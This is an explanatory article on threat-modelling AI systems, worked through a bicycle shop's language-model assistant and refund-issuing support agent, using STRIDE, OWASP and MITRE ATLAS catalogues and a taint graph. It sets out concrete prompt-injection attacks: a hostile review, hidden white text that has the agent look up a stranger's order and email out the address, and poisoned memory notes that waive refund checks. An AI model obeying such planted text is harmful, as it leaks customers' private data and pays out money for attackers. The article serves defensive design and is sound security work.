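# Component-by-component security checklists for AI systems

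## Threat modelling and what an AI component changes

A component-by-component security checklist is a fixed set of questions that an analyst answers about each part of a computer system to find out how an attacker could misuse it. Such checklists belong to threat modelling, the practice of describing what a system consists of, working out what could go wrong in it and deciding what to do about that, preferably before the system is finished. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) dates Microsoft's first written method, which was used to analyse ordinary programs, to 1999. An AI component, which is any part of a system whose output comes from a trained model, behaves differently enough from ordinary programs that companies and government agencies have started to publish separate guidance for it.

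### Four questions

Threat modellers commonly organise the work around four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives the wording he arrived at between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to rephrase it, because small changes have effects. For example, teams that ask "What are we building?" instead of "What are we working on?" tend to consider the whole product, including finished parts, and then spend their time reopening decisions that are hard to change. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that an executive who fears losing customers and a programmer who fears a malformed file can both answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a "threat".

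A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it by redesigning the feature, accepting it, or passing it to somebody else. "Did we do a good job?" started as a mechanical check, such as whether there is a diagram and whether someone filed the bugs. Shostack now also uses it to find out whether the people involved would do the exercise again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses "a good enough job" instead. He grants that this wording can help organisations that are just starting, but thinks it weakens the long-term view because "good enough" is so hard to assess.

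The questions aren't specific to computers, and Shostack says they work for crossing a busy street. Because they are so general, a team that asks "What can go wrong?" about a trained model without further help has only its members' knowledge of trained models to draw on.

### A web shop with no AI in it

Take a small web shop that sells bicycle parts. Shoppers browse a catalogue, place orders and write reviews. The web server stores all of this and sends card payments to an outside company. The owner logs in to a staff page to change prices and issue refunds.

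A data-flow diagram represents the shop with four kinds of element: rectangles for people and systems outside the shop's control, circles for running code, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data on the move. The shop's diagram has seven shapes (shopper, owner, payment company, web server, catalogue, orders, reviews) and about a dozen arrows. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* traces the technique to the structured analysis of the 1970s and notes that no formal standard defines the shapes. According to Shostack, Microsoft adopted it because engineers understand it easily and many attacks on software involve data flowing through the system. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

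Drawing such a diagram is harder than it looks, because it is easy to leave out a data flow. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, works through a system that collects accounting files from a sales force. Its first diagram includes a database that receives data but that nobody reads. The customer had not mentioned anyone reading it, but somebody will, and the diagram has to include that reader because their access is a security matter. The same mistake is easy to make with the bicycle shop's reviews, by drawing the arrow going in and forgetting the ones coming out.

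Security analysts also draw a dotted line for the privilege boundary, which many sources call a trust boundary. Shostack defines it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. In the shop, one such line runs between the shopper's browser and the server, since a shopper may place an order but may not rewrite the order database. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that data crossing a boundary may need to be treated as untrusted, so that the receiving side validates or blocks it. Hernan and colleagues go further and draw everything on the far side as a rectangle with no inner detail, because an attacker need not use the shop's software. A web page that refuses an order for minus three inner tubes offers no protection if someone can write the request by hand. Hernan and colleagues also call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective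 part of the diagram.

Microsoft's engineers searched the diagram for threats using STRIDE, an acronym for six classes of threat. They checked each element only for the classes that experience had taught them to expect there.

| Class | Meaning | Elements to check | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | Running code, outside parties | A thief logs in with the owner's password |
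| Tampering | Unauthorised change to data | Running code, flows, stores | A shopper edits the price inside an order request |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Running code, outside parties, logs | A customer denies an order and the shop kept no record |
| Information disclosure | A leak to someone with no right to the data | Running code, flows, stores | A shopper opens a stranger's order by changing its number |
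| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | Running code, flows, stores | A flood of requests takes the site down during a sale |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | Running code | A shopper reaches the refund page |

The pairings came from an unpublished Microsoft analysis of reported vulnerabilities, and Shostack does not claim that they hold everywhere. He expects other organisations to extend or replace the list, as the makers of AI checklists have had to do.

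Analysing threats one component at a time can miss those that arise when components are combined, as the method's inventors acknowledged from the start. Hernan and colleagues write that a team that has dealt with all the threats to each component can argue that the system is secure, but nobody can prove it. They explain that threats often appear only when sound components are joined, because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Analysing progressively larger groups of components is the obvious remedy, but Shostack is wary of it because the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings the team can act on.

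### Adding a language model

Suppose the owner now adds an assistant that answers questions such as whether a given chain fits a given bicycle. The assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. For each question, the server assembles a prompt, a single text containing the owner's instructions, the shopper's question, and some catalogue entries and reviews that seem relevant. Fetching stored material and putting it into the prompt is called retrieval. The model is one more circle on the diagram, and all six STRIDE classes apply to it as they do to any running code.

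The trouble is that the model receives instructions and data in a single text. Web developers know a similar, older problem, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a search box and a poorly written program passes it to the database to execute. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's input, so the database can never execute the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model offers no place to apply such a fix. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next. Developers can label a passage as data, which lowers the success rate of attacks, but nothing in the model enforces the label.

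Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its source had no authority to give one. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as a shopper who tells a shop's assistant to disregard the owner's rules and promise a discount. In the indirect form, the text is in something the model reads, so the attacker never needs to use the assistant. A rival could post a pump review that tells the assistant to call every pump in the shop unsafe, and the next shopper to ask about pumps would trigger the instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form when people assumed that the user did the prompting, and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. The usual textbook example, described by both David C and *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), is a job candidate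 whose CV contains an order to approve the candidate.

Adding a model changes the risk posed by existing elements in the diagram, even if nobody has altered them. The reviews sit in the shop's own database, on the trusted side of the line. Previously the server only had to display them safely, but now they also reach a model that may follow instructions written in them. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter with a worked diagram of an AI application, puts the model and the databases behind it in a high-trust zone, where data can reasonably be assumed to be accurate. That is sensible for a database that only staff can add to, but shoppers' reviews bring strangers' text into the zone, where it flows directly to the model.

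Language models are also non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The owner could test a hostile review twenty times without a failure and still see the attack succeed on the twenty-first. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) concludes that analysts have to reason about ranges of behaviour. It also rejects ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million failure can occur thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide. Microsoft would instead prioritise risks by severity and use likelihood to choose the kind of response.

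A bicycle shop does not have that kind of traffic, but an attacker can repeat an attempt as often as the shop allows. This problem is not entirely new. Hernan and colleagues warned in 2006 that attackers will deliberately trigger a flaw even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident. Microsoft's own 2008 method listed accepting a risk among the options, so Microsoft also overstates the contrast when it describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that teams can remove risks completely. The change is that the owner can no longer read the code and say what the component will do with a given input.

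### When the model chooses the next step

So far the assistant only writes answers. The owner may later give it tools, which are functions or outside services that a model can call to read data or take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a voucher. Memory is text that the system saves and adds to later prompts, such as a note that a customer rides a touring bike. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, usually over several steps.

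Terms for these systems vary. In December 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a large language model (LLM) with retrieval, tools and memory as their basic building block and called it an "augmented LLM". Willison, in *Building effective agents*, liked the term because it had never felt right to him to call that alone an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and four other agencies. It lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. These differences hardly matter for an inventory, since the parts are much the same on every list.

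In the original shop, a programmer had decided the sequence of arrows, with payment first, then the order record, then the confirmation. An agent chooses the sequence while it runs. Anthropic noted that models could already write their own search queries, pick their tools and decide what to retain. The analyst therefore has to draw every arrow the model could use, including those the designer never expected it to combine.

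A successful injection also does more damage. David C rates the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the shop, someone who posts a review can use the voucher tool through another shopper's conversation. Security engineers call the assistant in this case a confused deputy, meaning a component with privileges that makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. He bases this on how the models work, though he doesn't prove it, and advises limiting the system's actions with conventional code and relying less on keeping bad text out. He likes a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops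 to that party's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read strangers' reviews could not issue vouchers, which is safe but may well annoy the shop's owner.

An AI assistant's memory can delay the effect of an attack. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and a hidden instruction in the button is saved to the assistant's memory. Weeks later the assistant strongly recommends one cloud provider, and the company signs a contract worth millions. In STRIDE, this is tampering with a data store, but an analyst would find it only by treating the memory as a store and asking who can write to it.

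### What a checklist adds, and what it needs

The alternative to a checklist is to have knowledgeable people brainstorm together. Shostack reports that early sessions at Microsoft often took this form and had problems with completeness and repeatability, even with experts. Hernan and colleagues explain that such an analysis is limited by what people know and what they happen to remember that day. A checklist with a fixed order has analysts consider every part, including the dull ones. It also leaves a record of their answers, so a second analyst can see that nobody considered the reviews, or that somebody did and gave a bad reason for moving on.

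Microsoft's design-review guidance recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. Shostack, who was also writing at Microsoft, had found the advice to think like an attacker meaningless to many engineers, and suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see how it feels. He guessed that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. An expert may get little from a checklist, but experts don't usually do the work. The Manifesto's warning against "checkbox compliance" is fair, as is the advice in Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* to avoid treating the exercise as a one-time checklist, but both apply to filling in the list once, for form's sake.

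A more serious limit is that the list only covers what is on the diagram. Suppose the owner had the shop checked when the assistant read only the catalogue, and six months later a developer began adding reviews to the prompt. Anyone who repeats the checklist on the old diagram can answer every question honestly and find nothing wrong. In 2008, Shostack was already asking for tools that could compare a threat model with the code, because "the model is not the code". The two can diverge more easily in AI systems, since a small edit to how the server assembles a prompt can turn a harmless store into a source of instructions. In 2026, Microsoft advised mapping the system as it really operates and treating prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. It added that many teams see AI systems fail in the gaps between components more often than at the obvious boundaries. Hernan and colleagues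 had earlier raised the same concern about joining sound parts together.

Published procedures for AI systems differ in wording and scope, but they share five core questions: what the AI components are, what type each one is, what is known to go wrong with that type, which data flows cross a privilege boundary, and where the system uses its own output as input.

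## The five questions worked through on a customer-support agent

Suppose the bicycle shop grows, and the owner puts an agent in charge of the support inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, searches help articles and an order database, keeps notes on customers, sends replies and issues refunds. It can refund up to 200 dollars by itself, but a staff member must approve anything larger.

In this example, a customer emails support because her 38-dollar chain arrived with a broken link. A classifier, a small model that sorts inputs into categories, first scores her email for signs of prompt injection. Ordinary code sets high-scoring emails aside for staff. If hers passes, a program called the prompt builder makes a prompt from the email, the owner's instructions and any notes from her earlier conversations. The planner, the language model at the centre of the agent, reads this prompt and chooses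 one of four tools. It looks up her order, searches the help articles for the returns policy, refunds 38 dollars and sends her a reply. The prompt builder adds each result to the prompt before the planner makes its next choice. When the case closes, a second language model, the summariser, reads the whole conversation and writes a few lines in her notes.

### Listing the parts and giving each a type

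Four parts of this system get their output from a trained model: the planner, the embedding model, the summariser and the injection classifier. Asked which part is AI, the owner would probably name only the planner. The embedding model is easy to overlook because it sits inside the article search. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, which lets a customer who writes "my gears slip" find an article on derailleur adjustment. The summariser is easy to miss because it runs only after the conversation has ended. People may not think of the injection classifier as a target because it is there for protection, but anyone who learns what it lets through has a way into the system.

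To avoid missing such parts, an analyst can check, for every arrow in the diagram, whether ordinary code or a trained model produced the data it carries. Tools that read a system's code can build part of this inventory automatically.

The type of each part determines which known weaknesses to check. Google's *Focus on Agents* maps the parts of an agent, and these can serve as the types. An application gathers requests and surrounding information, and a perception layer prepares them for the "reasoning core", which plans and chooses actions. The map also includes memory, tools, retrieved content, "auxiliary models" and a last stage that formats the output for display.

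| Part | What it does | Trained model? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails | Bring in requests from anyone who has the address | No | User query and retrieved content |
| Injection classifier | Scores each email for injection | Yes | Auxiliary model |
| Owner's instructions | Set out the refund policy and the tone of replies | No | System instructions |
| Prompt builder | Joins all the texts into one prompt | No | Perception |
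| Planner | Chooses tool calls and writes replies | Yes | Reasoning core |
| Embedding model | Turns queries and articles into numbers | Yes | Auxiliary model |
| Help articles | Hold advice that staff have written | No | Retrieved content |
| Article search | Finds the articles closest to a query | No | Tool |
| Order database | Holds orders, addresses and delivery notes | No | Ordinary software and retrieved content |
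| Order lookup | Fetches an order by its number | No | Tool |
| Summariser | Writes notes on finished conversations | Yes | Auxiliary model |
| Customer notes | Carry information into later conversations | No | Memory |
| Reply tool | Sends email in the shop's name | No | Tool and response rendering |
| Refund tool | Pays up to 200 dollars, passes on larger requests | No | Tool |
| Approval page | Shows large refunds to a member of staff | No | Ordinary software, response rendering and a person |

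The emails fit the map least well. Google distinguishes between trusted commands from the agent's "controlling user" and untrusted information from elsewhere, which suits a personal assistant that works for the person typing. The shop's agent works for the owner, but the emails come from strangers. Classifying them only as "user query" would give every stranger the controlling user's authority. The emails are therefore also classified as retrieved content and get the checks for both types.

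Google's example of an auxiliary model is a safety classifier, so classing the embedding model and the summariser as auxiliary models is a judgement call. The choice matters little as long as the analyst remembers that whatever the summariser writes becomes memory. The shop has no component of the type "protocol" because all its tools are its own code. If the owner connected the agent to the payment company's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools, that connection would need its own row.

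### Attaching known weaknesses to each type

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose members publish ranked lists of security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any program built on a language model, and the third version came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and the poisoning of data and models. Unbounded consumption (runaway use that drives up costs) is sixth, misinformation is seventh, and hidden context exposure, in which the owner's instructions or tool definitions leak, is eighth. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numbers behind the article search, are ninth. Improper output handling, where another program acts on the model's output without checking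 it, is last. According to OWASP (2026), the compilers tested experts' opinions against thousands of recorded incidents.

Experts rank prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if few attackers had tried. An analyst can use the list without settling this, because an attacker could use injection to bring about several of the other entries, such as disclosure and excessive agency.

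OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries coded ASI01 to ASI10. More than 100 people contributed, and the review board included people from NIST, the US standards institute, and the Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) goes through the entries with an example of each. The codes in the LLM list, LLM01 to LLM10, follow the ranking and change with each edition, so a record that gives a code without the year is ambiguous. For example, LLM10 meant unbounded consumption in 2025 and means improper output handling in 2026, according to a table of old and new positions in CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

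MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. OWASP's entries name risks to an application, whereas ATLAS breaks an attack into techniques and groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage. ATLAS changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, up from 66 a month earlier. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases and has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Several of its agent techniques came from a collaboration with Zenity, which sells security for agents.

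CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public register of flaws in particular versions of particular products, each with its own number. The analyst uses it to check the shop's ordinary software, such as the mail server, the database program and the search package, looking up each by name and version. Unlike an OWASP entry, which describes a kind of weakness that any agent may have, a CVE record describes a specific defect that an update can often remove. The register is unlikely to cover the prompt builder, because the shop wrote it itself.

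The table matches entries from these catalogues to the shop's types, using the 2026 numbering for the LLM list. Codes that begin with AML come from ATLAS.

| Type | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| Reasoning core | Prompt injection (LLM01), excessive agency (LLM03), misinformation (LLM07), agent goal hijack (ASI01), rogue agents (ASI10) |
| Auxiliary models | Supply chain risks (LLM04), data and model poisoning (LLM05); for the summariser, also prompt injection (LLM01) |
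| System instructions | Hidden context exposure (LLM08) |
| Perception | Prompt injection (LLM01), unbounded consumption (LLM06) |
| Retrieved content | Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09), AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) |
| Memory | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06), AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) |
| Tools | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) |
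| Response rendering | Improper output handling (LLM10) |
| The person who approves | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) |
| Ordinary software | CVE records for each product and version |

Several MITRE entries describe weaknesses that the six STRIDE classes cover only in general terms. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes between planting text in an agent's memory and planting it in a conversation thread that the model will reread, and the shop's agent has both. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes an attacker who leaves content where one of the agent's tools will fetch it. In the shop, that could be the delivery note on an order, where shoppers normally write things like "leave it with the neighbour". *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altering the tool itself, for instance by changing the description the model uses to work out what the tool is for. This is harder for outsiders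 because the tools are the shop's own code, but it is no harder for a disgruntled developer.

The rogue-agent entry also applies without an attacker. Google gives the example of an agent that shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". The shop's planner could make the same mistake if two customers are called Smith.

Some entries don't apply, and the analyst should write down why. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures across agents (ASI08) require a second agent. Unexpected code execution (ASI05) needs a tool that runs code, which the planner doesn't have. If a developer later adds such a tool, reviewers can tell from the written reason that the answer for ASI05 no longer holds.

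OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) reduces the work of looking up entries by hand by linking 51 vulnerabilities to protective measures in 25 other frameworks, including ATLAS. The experimental evidence behind the entries is uneven. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of agent security and looks closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released their materials. Those 22 concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools against single agents, which account for most of the shop's table. They give less coverage to threats that persist over long periods or work through people, so there is less evidence for the entries on long-lived notes and the approver. Baek and colleagues make this claim only about the studies they selected.

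An entry in the table also does not prove a weakness. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a scanner's finding counts as a compromise only once someone shows that an attacker could use it to cause harm. To show this, the analyst needs to know how the parts connect.

### Tracing what an outsider can influence

A data-flow diagram is a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The points are the parts of the system. V is the set of parts, E is the set of arrows, and an arrow (u, v) means that data can move from part u to part v. The analyst then makes three decisions about the parts.

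- S is the set of untrusted sources, the parts into which an outsider can put text.
- Some parts carry out sensitive actions, meaning tool calls or disclosures that would cause harm if an attacker controlled them.
- Every part v has a privilege level p(v), which is higher the more the part can do or the more other parts rely on it.

Taint marks data that an untrusted party could have influenced. The tainted set T consists of S and every part reachable from S by following arrows. A flow (u, v) is flagged if u is in T and either v carries out a sensitive action or p(v) > p(u).

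For the shop, level 0 is the outside world, level 1 covers parts that handle text but can't start actions, and level 2 covers parts that choose or carry out actions or hold information that later conversations rely on. Level 3 is for the people who set the rules or can release payments of any size.

| From | Level | To |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails | 0 | Injection classifier, prompt builder |
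| Injection classifier | 1 | Prompt builder |
| Owner's instructions | 3 | Prompt builder |
| Prompt builder | 1 | Planner, summariser |
| Planner | 2 | Embedding model, order lookup, reply tool, refund tool |
| Embedding model | 1 | Article search |
| Help articles | 2 | Embedding model, article search |
| Article search | 1 | Prompt builder |
| Order database | 2 | Order lookup |
| Order lookup | 2 | Prompt builder |
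| Summariser | 1 | Customer notes |
| Customer notes | 2 | Prompt builder |
| Reply tool | 2 | Prompt builder, customers' emails |
| Refund tool | 2 | Prompt builder, order database, approval page |
| Approval page | 3 | Refund tool |

The reply tool has an arrow back to customers' emails because mail programs usually quote the message a person is answering. The refund tool records each refund in the order database, along with the planner's stated reason.

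There are two untrusted sources. The emails are the obvious one, and the order database is the other because of its delivery notes. To spread the taint, the analyst marks both sources, then marks everything their arrows lead to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Here that takes four rounds:

1. The injection classifier, the prompt builder and the order lookup.
2. The planner and the summariser.
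3. The embedding model, the reply tool, the refund tool and the customer notes.
4. The article search and the approval page.

Thirteen of the fifteen parts are now tainted. Only the owner's instructions and the help articles stay clean, because no arrow leads into them. If the owner let suppliers upload their manuals to the help library, the articles would become a third source.

The order lookup, the reply tool and the refund tool carry out sensitive actions. The lookup is included because it can fetch anybody's address. Checking the 24 arrows against the definition flags ten flows.

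| Flagged flow | Why | What an attacker might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails → injection classifier | Higher level | Hostile text that scores as harmless |
| Customers' emails → prompt builder | Higher level | Hostile text in the prompt |
| Prompt builder → planner | Higher level | A planner that pursues the attacker's goal |
| Summariser → customer notes | Higher level | An instruction that outlives the conversation |
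| Planner → order lookup | Sensitive action | A stranger's order and address in the prompt |
| Order database → order lookup | Sensitive action | Stored text that runs as a database command |
| Planner → reply tool | Sensitive action | Private data in an email to the attacker |
| Planner → refund tool | Sensitive action | Up to 200 dollars per call |
| Refund tool → approval page | Higher level | A false account of the case in front of the approver |
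| Approval page → refund tool | Sensitive action | A large refund that the approver released on false facts |

Some of these flows are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination. Suppose an attacker emails about a broken pump and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up order 5513 and include the delivery address in the answer. Looking up orders and sending replies are both normal for this agent, but together they give the attacker a stranger's home address without any tool exceeding its permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues also describe in agents.

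The direction of the arrows makes this route visible. Baek and colleagues label each threat with the parts it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of system in which researchers have tested it. They note that an attack may enter at one boundary, corrupt something elsewhere and do its damage in a third place, but their labels do not record the order of events. The graph records that order, though it takes more drawing. Official guidance, in particular from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, also recommends tracing taint this way.

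Reachability overstates the danger in some places. The embedding model is tainted, but it outputs only numbers, and an attacker can hardly pass an instruction through them. At most, an attacker could influence which of the staff's own articles the system retrieves. The flow from the order database to the order lookup is another likely false alarm. It would matter only if the lookup program were vulnerable to SQL injection, and a programmer can check for that in a few minutes and close the entry.

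Forgetting to draw an arrow is the worse error, because a missing arrow can't be flagged. The next step is to test the remaining flows. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the test report to include how often the attack worked and under what conditions, because the model's behaviour varies between runs.

### Finding where output comes back as input

A strongly connected component is a group of parts in which every part can reach every other by following arrows, and to which no other part can be added without breaking this rule. A component is a loop if it has at least two parts, or if it is a single part with an arrow to itself. Taint that enters any part of a loop reaches all of it, because a path leads from that part to every other part and taint passes along every arrow on the path.

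In the shop, all thirteen tainted parts form one component. This discouraging result comes from the way agents work, since nearly everything the planner triggers returns to the prompt builder. The owner can learn little from the component alone about where to intervene, so the analyst has to work out how long hostile text can survive in each circuit inside it.

The shortest loop runs from the planner through a lookup and back to the prompt, and it ends with the conversation. The mail loop runs through the reply tool and the customer's answer, so it can take days, or finish immediately if the customer has an automatic out-of-office reply. In that case, the two programs would reply to each other all night at the shop's expense, causing unbounded consumption without an attacker. The reason stated in the refund tool stays in the order database and comes back whenever the agent looks up that order.

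The loop through the notes deserves the most attention. An attacker could write an email that leads the summariser to record the sender as a trade partner whose refunds need no checks. On the next visit, the prompt builder passes this to the planner as something the shop already knows. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model, which moves the risks of retraining out of a controlled process and into daily operation.

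The injection classifier can't help here, because it only checks incoming emails. Eight arrows lead into the prompt builder and seven of them start from tainted parts, but the classifier checks the text on only one.

Loops also make it impractical to test an agent by trying everything it might do. With four tools to choose from at each step, a ten-step run has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of tools. Checking one per second would take about twelve days, even without varying the order numbers, sums and wording. The number of sequences depends on how freely the model picks its steps, which NVIDIA grades on a scale of autonomy levels. The graph has 24 arrows however long the run is, which is the practical reason for analysing arrows first.

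Most of the million sequences are unrealistic, but even those can reveal problems. One consists of ten refunds in a row. The refund tool checks only that each payment is within the 200-dollar limit, so ten calls could pay out 2,000 dollars without any member of staff seeing them. The owner presumably thought the limit capped the total the agent could give away.

Repetition also raises the chance that an injection succeeds. Suppose a hostile text has a 1% chance of succeeding each time the planner reads it. If the planner reads it 100 times and the readings are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the chance per reading is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 readings and about 63% over 1,000.

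Independence is a strong assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If exactly one of 100 wordings works, and works every time, an attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too. An attacker who instead tries each wording once in random order is certain to succeed, even though each attempt, taken alone, has a 1% chance. The average number of successes is one in both cases, as it is when attempts are independent, and dependence only changes how the successes cluster.

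Real attackers are likely to be closer to the person with the list, since they can reword a failed email and learn from the agent's replies. One successful attack can also leave text in the notes that makes the next more likely to succeed, while staff who spot an attempt and block the sender make further successes less likely. The 63% is therefore best read as a warning that small chances add up over many attempts. The same arithmetic applies to short tests. If the agent fails 1% of the time, twenty independent tries have an 82% chance of showing no failures.

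### The finished record and the changes it suggests

The whole analysis fits on one page.

| Question | Answer for the support agent |
|---|---|
| What are the AI components? | Planner, embedding model, summariser, injection classifier |
| What type is each? | Planner: reasoning core. The others: auxiliary models. The eleven remaining parts also have types, and emails count as retrieved content |
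| What is known to go wrong with each type? | Mainly LLM01, LLM02, LLM03 and LLM10 (2026 edition), ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 and ASI09, AML.T0080 and AML.T0099 (with the ATLAS release and date), and CVE records for the mail server, database and search package. Not applicable: ASI05, ASI07, ASI08 |
| Which flows cross a privilege boundary? | Two untrusted sources, thirteen tainted parts, ten flagged flows. Most serious: order lookup followed by reply, refunds, and notes |
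| Where does output return as input? | One component of thirteen parts, with circuits through tool results, customers' answers, refund records and notes |
| Open points | The refund limit applies per call. The classifier reads only emails. The approver sees the planner's account of the case |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice on injection is to assume a hostile text will eventually get through, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output may reach. The shop can apply this by limiting the agent, in each conversation, to the rights of the customer it is dealing with. The owner might accept this version of the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, because a customer may legitimately ask for a refund.

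Ordinary code would enforce it. Since anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, the customer first has to log in through a link. The order lookup takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders, whatever order number the planner supplies. The reply tool sends to the address on the account and removes images and outside links, because an agent can leak data through the web address of an image, as Google points out. The refund tool checks that the order exists and that total refunds don't exceed its price, and it pays only to the card the customer used. The 200-dollar limit applies to each customer per month.

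With these rules in place, an attacker who completely controlled the planner could read their own orders, send themselves strange emails and get up to 200 dollars back on their purchases. The instruction to fetch order 5513 would fail at the lookup. The rules also help an honest customer who forwards a suspicious message and asks whether the shop sent it. The planner reads the stranger's text, but it can reply only to the customer.

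The summariser could write its notes as fixed fields, such as the type of bicycle and the preferred language, with values chosen from a list. An attacker could still cause a wrong value but could not insert an instruction into a field. The approval page should show the customer's own words and the facts from the order database next to the planner's recommendation, so that the approver can compare them. A cap on steps per conversation and on replies per day would deal with the out-of-office problem.

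Google goes further and recommends user approval for any action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. This makes sense for a personal assistant. In the shop, however, the customer may be the attacker and would approve the refund, so staff have to approve it instead. But staff who must approve every refund for a 38-dollar chain may soon stop reading the requests.

All ten flows stay flagged after these changes because outsiders can still influence them, but each can do less damage. The rules don't address some harms, such as a customer lying about a broken chain or the planner recommending the wrong one. One drawback of the changes is that customers must log in before they get help with an order. Another is that the fixed fields leave no place to record that somebody's hands are too small for standard brake levers. The owner has to decide whether the notes are worth keeping.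 Without them, the summariser could go too, which would remove two of the loop's thirteen parts, including the one where hostile text can remain for months.

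## Lists of risks by component before agents: Microsoft and the Berryville Institute

In the winter of 2019–20, Microsoft and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia, each published a list of risks for engineers to work through. Companies that used machine learning then often trained a model themselves, or adapted somebody else's, for a single job such as catching spam. Both lists deal largely with training data, the examples from which a model learns. A shop like this one would buy its language models ready-made, and the OWASP and MITRE catalogues cover agents far better, but the early lists still contain questions the shop's owner should answer.

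### Microsoft's questions of 2019

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* to get security engineers and data scientists to talk to each other. Security engineers seldom know how to train a model, and data scientists seldom know how attackers work, so the document begins with three groups of questions for both to discuss in a design review. It then lists eleven threats and their countermeasures, mainly for the data scientists.

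The first group of questions starts from the assumption that an attacker has already tampered with the training data or compromised the company that supplies it. The team must say how it would notice, and whether it could trace a bad record to the day it arrived, isolate it and go back to an earlier version of the model. If users supply the data, how does the team check it? If the data comes from an online source, would the supplier report a break-in, and is the supplier "even capable of that"? Other questions in the group concern the finished model, including whether it returns raw confidence scores that somebody could record and how the team would find out about wrong answers that cause no error message.

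Marshall and colleagues say this changes how to view trust boundaries, because it adds training data stores and the machines that hold them to the threat model. Shostack, who reviewed the advice in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog, was puzzled by this and saw only a reminder to keep track of all the boundaries. He thinks asking whether a team trains on users' input amounts to asking whether it has drawn a data-flow diagram that includes the training data. He is right about the method, but a data scientist who has never drawn such a diagram may need the more direct question about users' input.

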